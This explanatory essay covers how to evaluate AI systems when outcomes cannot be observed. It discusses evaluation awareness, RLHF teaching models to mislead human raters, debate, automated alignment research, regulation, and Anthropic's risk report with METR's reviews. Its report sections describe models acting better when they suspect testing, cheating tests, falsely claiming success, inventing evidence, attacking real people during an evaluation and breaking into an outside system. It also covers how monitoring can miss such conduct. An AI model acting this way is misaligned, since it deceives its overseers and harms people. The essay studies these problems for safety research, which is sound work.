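An AI system may behave differently because it is in an experiment. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour. A model that detects signs of a test does not always behave differently, but because it might, its good behaviour in the test is harder to interpret.

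Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test cases but suspects it is being tested in 960 of them. If suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, the 95% upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour is about 0.3%. If suspicion might suppress bad behaviour, only the other 40 cases show how the model behaves when it suspects nothing, and the bound rises to about 7%. The 7% bound also assumes that those 40 cases resemble real use.

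Models sometimes behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous writer peralice (2026) describes a small experiment that used a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative.

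In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found a difference in the opposite direction. They compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). References to being tested appeared in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 24% of the real ones.

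The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed it. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen then told the models only that they were in a test, success rates did not change significantly, but stating the right purpose raised them substantially and stating the wrong one lowered them substantially. The real cases matched the test only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

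A tester therefore cannot correct for a model's suspicion of being tested by assuming that models always behave better in tests. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a model's awareness of being tested can lead developers to overestimate or underestimate how often it will misbehave in real use.

Suspicion is also difficult to measure, because models often do not mention it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic therefore also examines models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audits. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of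 whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how far to adjust the test results.

Bad behaviour by a model that suspects it is being tested is easier to interpret, because the model can have the same suspicion when it isn't being tested. During an evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model describes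 the setting as a simulation in its reasoning.

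## Expert judgement of the reasoning

When nobody can observe an outcome, people often ask experts whether an AI system's reasoning is sound. Developers also use experts' opinions as the correct answers when they train and test systems. A system's reported accuracy may then measure only how often it agrees with those experts.

### How developers decide what is correct

*The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) describes 11 months of observing managers at a large health care organisation as they tested five medical AI tools. The sellers had promised impressive results for all five, but several did extremely poorly in the organisation's own trials.

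One tool classified mammograms as likely cancer or likely benign, and its developers reported that it beat every expert in a test. The managers asked how the developers had decided which answers were correct, and learned that a panel of radiologists had judged each case from the same single mammogram as the tool. Biopsies and patients' later health would have been a much better standard, but they are expensive to collect, and most patients never have a biopsy. Even without one, radiologists would normally compare several kinds of image, consider the patient's history and look for changes over several appointments. The managers decided to develop a new tool with better labels instead.

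A tool can outscore experts on a test scored against a panel's labels without being more accurate than they are. Suppose the panel's labels are right for 85% of mammograms. A radiologist who was always right would agree with only 85% of the labels. A tool that imitated the panel well might agree with 95% of them and so score higher, although it would be right about only 80% to 90% of the mammograms.

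Lebovitz and colleagues studied one organisation, so they cannot show how common such labels are. But many fields have no better standard. Experts have no single agreed way to check where the edge of a brain tumour lies. Hiring tools often count candidates as good if they passed the interviews, whether or not they later did the job well. Developers also may not know how much their experts agree with each other. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on testing AI for mental health, cites a review in which most of the major papers on training from human ratings did not report agreement between raters.

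### Judging ideas before anyone tries them

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) directly tested expert judgment. Researchers randomly assigned each of 43 experts a research idea to carry out. Human experts had written some of the ideas and a language model the rest. Reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers rated the AI's ideas 6.00 on average for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Afterwards the averages were 4.13 and 4.78. The human ideas' later lead could be due to chance, but the AI's large lead had disappeared.

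The average score for human ideas barely changed. Someone who tested the reviewers only on human ideas would have found no sign that they were too generous, and might have trusted their high scores for the AI's ideas. The final scores were still opinions, but the reviewers could now see experimental results instead of guessing them.

### Training a system to be convincing

An expert's approval is evidence for an argument only if experts approve right arguments more often than wrong ones. Let $r$ be the share of right arguments that they approve and $w$ the share of wrong ones. If half of all the arguments are right, the chance that an approved argument is right is

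$$\frac{r}{r+w}.$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $w = 0.3$, this chance is 75%. If the system learns to make its wrong arguments more convincing and $w$ rises to 0.8, the chance falls to 53%. The experts would approve 85% of the arguments instead of 60%, so the system would seem to have improved.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval has this effect. They used automatic stand-ins for human ratings to train small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

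In one of two experiments with stories, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% before the models were trained to 65.1% afterwards. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models' answers and programs were correct hardly more often than before. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tended to run.

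Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the original study's code cut the stories so short that at least 86% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. Training was therefore unlikely to make the model's answers more accurate, but it could still make them more convincing. When they reran one experiment with full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human judgments or rerun the other two experiments. Another version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that real raters often have no time to check a long source either.

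The 2024 study is therefore weak evidence about training in which raters can check the answers. It is more relevant to claims with missing outcomes, because judges of those claims must also rely mostly on how the argument sounds.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar effect. Training on ratings raised the share of responses with a perfect score to over 80%. On the same benchmark, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to mislead. This fits the online-shop experiment, in which a chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to invent product features.

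### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to judge AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI model decides which is right. The judge does not need to work out the answer alone, because each side has a reason to expose the flaws in the other's case. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

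Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and several AI models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose which statement they believed, once before reading the debate and once after. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true.

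| Judge | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The people's improvement after debate was statistically significant, but guessing could explain more than half of it. The researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, and the people in the debate group started below 50% accuracy. A debate that merely confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy to 50%. The people with a single adviser started at about 50%, so they could not have gained in this way.

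Human judges were right more often when they were confident. In their debates, 61% of all final judgments were right, compared with 74% of those made with a reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100. When the researchers combined several people's answers and weighted confident ones more heavily, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

Debate significantly helped GPT-5.2 and significantly harmed Gemma, while Claude Sonnet 4's decline after debate could be due to chance. The stronger AI judges had probably learned many of the facts in training, so debate could help them only a little. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them, so some of the answers they counted as correct may be wrong.

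Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for why debate sometimes fails. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a second model endorsed or criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. For comparison, they also tested a judge that saw only the proposer's output. Adding the critic improved the judge's performance in three of five combinations of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from rejecting incorrect solutions.

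In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judge also checked the solution much less often after a critique, and treated the criticism as testimony to summarise. Debate therefore seems to need a critic that is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and a judge that checks the critic's claims. But with only five combinations, it is hard to separate these two conditions from the models' general ability. Extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough.

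A critic can also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained on a weaker judge's approval of its mathematics quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable throughout training and the model became more accurate. But the critic can also learn to exploit the judge unless developers constrain it. The researchers could measure these effects because software can check the answers to the mathematics problems.

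### Research that people check by thinking about it

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, is particularly hard to verify because some of its most important conclusions concern systems more capable than any that exist. If AI systems start doing this research, people will need to know whether to believe the results.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes research that people can check by measurement, experiment or proof from "conceptual" research, which they check mainly by thinking and arguing about it. The distinction depends on how people can check the research, not on how abstract the ideas are. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it is not conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions. A forecast about 2040 does count, because people have to judge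 it before the outcome is known.

Physicists and biologists agree on a great deal, while philosophers and futurists still disagree about basic questions. Carlsmith concludes that people are much worse at evaluating conceptual work than empirical work. Some alignment research is conceptual, such as identifying new ways an AI system could become dangerous or deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future system.

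How much a good argument proves also depends on where it came from. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent. This is reasonable if the suspect could not have invented such a story, but the same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would prove very little. Similarly, scientists reviewing a colleague's paper usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer. They may have no such reason when the paper comes from an AI system, so they have to examine the argument more carefully.

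### How many reviewed results can add up to a mistake

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more alignment research, and each generation helps establish whether the next is safe. At each stage, people or agents combine the research into an estimate of the probability that the next system is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate, which might form part of a safety case, could be disastrously overconfident even if none of the agents doing the research are scheming.

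Reviewers will probably find AI agents' errors harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval discourages the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that a reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an agent testing a model for scheming might use a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. Agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and their arguments may eventually depend on concepts that no human can follow.

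Agents that share training data and methods are also likely to share errors, as AI judges do. This matters most when someone combines many results. Suppose ten papers each report a test that found no scheming. Before reading them, a reviewer thinks that the model is as likely to be scheming as not. Each test misses scheming half of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tests' misses are independent, the chance that the model is scheming after ten clean results is

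$$\frac{0.5^{10}}{1 + 0.5^{10}} \approx 0.1\%.$$

Now suppose that all ten tests rely on the same theory of how the model works. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case every test would miss scheming. The chance that all ten tests miss it is then $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10} \approx 0.101$, so the chance that the model is scheming is

$$\frac{0.101}{1 + 0.101} \approx 9\%.$$

The risk is about ninety times higher than the reviewer would think, although each paper may report its own test correctly. Reading an eleventh paper based on the same theory would hardly help.

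The argument is mostly theoretical, though Bowkis and colleagues cite errors in models from earlier in 2026. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of its attempts. But they accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, so these figures do not show how common undetected errors are or will become.

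### Claims that are unsafe to verify

Scientists often discover errors of judgment by testing ideas. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after experiments and Einstein's theory undermined it. The mistake lasted for decades but did little harm.

Griffin (2026) points out in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that some claims are unsafe to test directly. The most direct test is often the most dangerous. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works in people, but a bad drug could kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to patients.

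Researchers who want to make AI more profitable can usually try an idea, see whether benchmark scores or profits improve, and abandon it if it fails. There may be no comparably direct and safe test of the claim that a superintelligent system would never try to take control from people. Releasing the system would test the claim, but could be catastrophic if the claim were false. Safer evidence, such as experiments on weaker models or experts' approval of the research, may not show what the stronger system would do.

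### Why experiments may still go a long way

Carlsmith is more optimistic, partly because much alignment research resembles ordinary science. Researchers have trained models to have hidden objectives and tested whether auditors can find them. They have also examined the internal computations behind false explanations. Models are far easier to inspect and alter than brains, and researchers can repeat experiments on them at computer speed.

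Conceptual claims can also become partly testable. Concerns about deceptive AI were largely theoretical until models became capable enough for researchers to study deception in experiments. Such experiments can refute some of the assumptions behind a prediction about a much stronger system, though they cannot settle how that system would behave.

Researchers can still train and test judges on results that arrive late. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then checking whether physicists from other fields can use the system to reproduce those results. Researchers could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing agents on completed research projects whose results appeared after the agents' training cutoff.

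Both sides agree that some judgment remains. Carlsmith accepts that even when a safety case is built from experiments, people must decide what the experiments jointly imply. Bowkis and colleagues respond to the hope of training on easier tasks by arguing that nobody can measure how well the training worked on a task that nobody can grade. Much of the disagreement is about how much judgment will be needed. Experiments can provide most of the evidence if each new system is only slightly more capable than one that researchers have already tested thoroughly, but reviewers will have to rely much more on arguments if it has important abilities that no earlier system had.

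### Making reasoning easier to check

An argument is easier to evaluate if its author states in advance what would refute it. An AI system that gives fusion power a 0.7 chance of supplying a grid in 2040 could add that it would lower this to 0.3 if no prototype had produced more energy than it used by 2033. The investor could then check part of the reasoning seven years early. Stating this condition would also prevent the system from explaining every setback as something it had expected, though a missed milestone would not prove the original forecast wrong.

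Splitting an argument into steps lets reviewers focus on the weakest ones. It also shows how small doubts add up. If a conclusion needs ten independent steps and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some steps will still require judgment, but splitting helps as long as each step is easier to judge than the whole argument. Reviewers also need to know which steps share an assumption, and Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that can record these connections.

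A critic can help the judge if it must name the step that fails and give a reason the judge can check, such as an input that makes a program crash. A critic's report of no errors is much weaker evidence, because the judge cannot easily tell whether the argument is sound or the critic was careless.

Researchers and AI systems can also record predictions before running an experiment. A system that claims to understand why a model deceives people should be able to predict how often the model will do so in a new situation. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on sets of related events, which would show whether the agents recognise when several pieces of evidence depend on the same thing.

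Reviewers can do the same with their own judgments. A committee that funds research could record the probability that each proposal will succeed and compute its Brier score when the projects end. It could also fund a few randomly chosen rejected proposals to check its rejections, like the bank with its test loans.

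## How much evidence regulators and safety reviewers require

A regulator can demand proof that an AI system works before anyone uses it, or allow its use on weaker evidence and require the developer to confirm the claim later. The second policy gets useful systems to people sooner, but it works only if the confirmation arrives and someone acts on it. Some trials meant to confirm that cancer drugs work were still running more than six years after the drugs received accelerated approval.

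### What a wrong decision costs

Suppose a hospital can start using an AI tool now or wait three years for the results of a trial. If the tool works, using it during those three years is worth $10 million. If it doesn't, it costs $1 million a month until somebody notices and turns it off. Let $p$ be the probability that the tool works, $B$ the gain if it does and $H$ the total loss if it does not. Starting now is better on average when

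$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{H}{B+H}.$$

| If the tool does not work | Loss $H$ | Probability needed to start now |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice after 2 months | $2 million | 17% |
| Staff notice after 30 months | $30 million | 75% |
| Staff notice after 2 months, but it has already done $988 million of permanent damage | $990 million | 99% |

The hospital can reasonably try a tool that will probably fail if it would notice the failure quickly and could undo the harm. It needs much stronger evidence if the harm would go unnoticed for years or be permanent.

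The threshold also depends on who bears the loss. A developer that would gain the $10 million but bear only a tenth of the $990 million loss would be willing to start at 91% instead of 99%. This is one reason not to leave the decision to the developer alone.

### What the FDA asks of medical AI

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to show the FDA that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, meaning it has the same purpose and is as safe and effective. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through a separate review, and the riskiest devices need full approval, usually based on clinical trials.

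A manufacturer of software that marks possible strokes on brain scans can often test it on stored scans that specialists have already diagnosed. Like a backtest, this can show how well the software recognises strokes in past cases, but not whether patients recover better when doctors use it.

Public summaries of AI devices cleared by the FDA rarely report patients' outcomes. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries for 691 devices cleared by July 2023. Only three reported outcomes for patients, and only six reported a randomised trial. Nearly half did not give the study's design. The FDA may have seen evidence that the summaries leave out, but doctors and patients cannot use that evidence unless it is made public.

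Regulators have good reasons not to require more evidence. A doctor normally checks the software's output, a hospital can turn it off, and a trial long enough to measure survival might outlast several versions of the product. But the doctor's check catches few errors if doctors come to rely on the software. Comparing each device with an earlier one can also lower standards over time. If each new device were allowed to catch 2% fewer strokes than the last, a device ten steps down the chain could catch 18% fewer than the original.

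Measuring performance after clearance could reveal such a decline. On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to do this (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The FDA's *Request for Public Comment* covered current, practical ways to measure performance in real use and to detect drift, including changes in a device's inputs and outputs. The questions also covered where the data should come from, what should trigger a response, and how people interact with the devices (In Compliance Magazine, *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

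The FDA said that the request did not set out proposed or final expectations, so it gave manufacturers no new duties. The request's focus on changes in inputs and outputs is practical because hospitals can see these changes immediately, but monitoring them can miss concept drift.

### What European law requires after sale

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime. These include many of the systems used in hiring, lending and the courts. Each provider must set up a monitoring system in proportion to the risks and include a plan for it in the AI system's technical documentation. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse relevant performance data so that it can judge whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements, which include an appropriate level of accuracy.

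These duties were to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts, that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 72 does not specify how many outcomes a provider must observe or for how long. A company that sells hiring software can observe outcomes only for the people its customers hired, a problem known as selective labels. The article exempts sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement authorities, which could include the outcomes needed to check a police force's risk scores.

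Article 73 separately requires providers to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them. This helps when an AI system causes an obvious injury, but it helps less when harm is spread thinly over many people, such as when a few more applicants are wrongly rejected each month.

### How medicine grades indirect evidence

Many organisations write medical treatment guidelines using GRADE, which includes a scale for how much weight to give a substitute outcome. Neither clearance nor Article 72 provides one. Reviewers using GRADE rate their certainty about each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies of treatments usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for flaws in the studies, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates, signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished,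 or indirectness, such as measuring a substitute outcome.

Evidence is indirect if it concerns different patients, a different treatment, a different comparison or a different outcome from the ones that matter. Using a surrogate outcome usually lowers the evidence's rating by one level, and sometimes by two. The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening was randomised, so its evidence that AI helps to find more cancers could rate as high. The same result would be moderate evidence at best that AI prevents deaths. Tumour response rates from a cancer drug trial without a comparison group would start at low and fall to very low when used as evidence about survival.

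GRADE's reasoning also applies to a backtest of AI forecasts, although it was not designed for them. Measuring accuracy does not require a randomised trial, so a well-run backtest could be good evidence of how accurately a system answers similar questions. Reviewers would mark it down if answers might have leaked, if most of the questions depended on one election, or if people wanted to use the system to forecast much further ahead than the backtest did. The backtest would be very weak evidence that people benefit from acting on the forecasts, because nobody acted on them.

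People should sometimes act on low-grade evidence rather than wait for better. GRADE rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation, and its guidance allows a strong recommendation on weak evidence when a patient's life is in danger. For example, a guideline can strongly recommend vitamin K, which helps blood clot, for a patient who has bleeding in the brain while taking the blood thinner warfarin. Waiting for better evidence would probably do more harm in this case than being wrong.

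### Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophe was low

Developers of the most capable AI models have to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and it would be too dangerous to wait and see. They can present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have long written such arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial version published in October 2025, rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute to a later catastrophe as very low, but not fully negligible.

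Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies similar reasoning to the models the company had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat stronger model for internal use only. A model counts as misaligned if it reasons in ways that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Such a model might, for example, sabotage safety research or copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

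The report divides the risk into three parts: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. For each part $k$, let $p_k$ be the probability that the misalignment exists, $h_k$ the harm it would be expected to cause, and $u_k$ the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The total is

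$$R = \sum_k p_k\,h_k\,u_k.$$

Anthropic argues that at least one factor in each part is small. Much of this argument depends on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight methods. If they lack this ability, a search that finds no serious misalignment is good evidence that there is none. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

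It also argues that a misaligned model would have to try many times to cause a catastrophe and would probably get caught. Suppose monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one in twenty is

$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 98.8\%.$$

But if there is a 30% chance that all twenty happen where nobody is monitoring, this falls to about 69%. In October, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its monitoring did not cover every deployment and might miss subtle misbehaviour, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

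In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts most of the claims about current models but finds several of the arguments weak. Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely. thezvi objects that success against eight dangers the company had already prepared for is a poor guide to how it would handle an unexpected one. This resembles testing a forecasting system on the questions it was trained on.

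Taken together, Anthropic's claims would have implied a very low risk, which was also its rating in February. It chose "low" instead because it had become less certain, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Neither rating is a number, so two readers could agree with the report and still disagree about whether to release the models, because one takes "low" to mean one chance in a hundred and the other takes it to mean one in a million.

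### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

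Jurkovic and colleagues' main criticism was the lack of good evidence that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% probability that a model is seriously misaligned. If the company's tests would catch serious misalignment 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1%. If they would catch it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 8%. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues also thought that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

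An argument from limited capabilities avoids some of this difficulty, because a model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect regardless of its goals. But every stronger model requires a new argument of this kind, and such arguments will eventually fail if models keep improving.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or prevent its publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

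METR had more access when it examined the report's section on AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the same section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. In both cases, METR mostly disagreed with Anthropic about how much Anthropic had shown.

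Anthropic does not present its assessment as proof. It acknowledges in its report that the models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, that their abilities might change suddenly with scale, and that some misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The company also wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", in a post about safety tests quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

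Anthropic also defends keeping some evidence private. METR's November study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating left out much of the underlying data at the company's request. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details would help other developers speed up too. That is a serious reason, since faster progress elsewhere could increase the risk METR was studying. Without the data, though, the public has to trust METR, whose access depends on Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, but that the arrangement is far less independent than the one for bank examiners.

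### Waiting or acting

The best argument for acting on incomplete evidence is that delay can do permanent harm too. Early access to cancer drugs added an estimated 76,000 years of life among American Medicare patients, some of whom would have died while waiting for better evidence. When an outcome will never be observed, a rule that requires it amounts to a permanent ban.

Developers add that a careful company may achieve little by waiting if others don't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can raise safety standards across the industry much more effectively if its own models are among the best. The delay could also increase the risk if less careful rivals took the lead.

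The best argument for waiting is that some harms cannot be undone, and people may discover them late. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real outside system during a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not find out until August, because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set that included this incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

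Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. Neither failure is known to have caused a catastrophe, but both suggest that a developer should not count on noticing a problem within weeks.

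A short delay can be worthwhile if people use the time well. Amodei says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, and at first gave access only to selected partners for cyberdefence. He thinks the company lost much of its several-month lead by waiting, but that the delay let many companies secure their systems first. Nobody can observe how many attacks an earlier release would have caused, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

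A limited trial can sometimes avoid the choice between waiting and full use. Suppose the hospital thinks its tool has a 50% chance of working and that, without a trial, staff would take 30 months to notice a failure. Full use would lose $10 million on average, since $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 30 = -10$. Instead, the hospital could use the tool on a tenth of its patients for three months and measure the results carefully. If the tool failed, the loss would be about $0.3 million. If it worked, the hospital would give up about $0.75 million of the $10 million by starting slowly. The average result is

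$$0.5 \times 9.25 - 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 4.5,$$

or a gain of about $4.5 million. Waiting three years would gain nothing over the same period.

This works only if three months are enough to see whether the tool helps, and if a failure among a tenth of the patients does about a tenth of the damage it would do among all of them. A trial of that length would show little about a treatment's effect on ten-year survival. It also wouldn't protect against a model that could do all its damage by escaping once.

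The confidence required for such a model can be too high to demonstrate. If a catastrophe would be 100,000 times as bad as a successful release would be good, the developer should be at least 99.999% sure that it will not happen. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this from experience would require about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, under conditions like those of real use. A developer that cannot provide such evidence can limit what the model can access. If that reduces the worst possible loss to 100 times the gain, about 99% confidence is enough.
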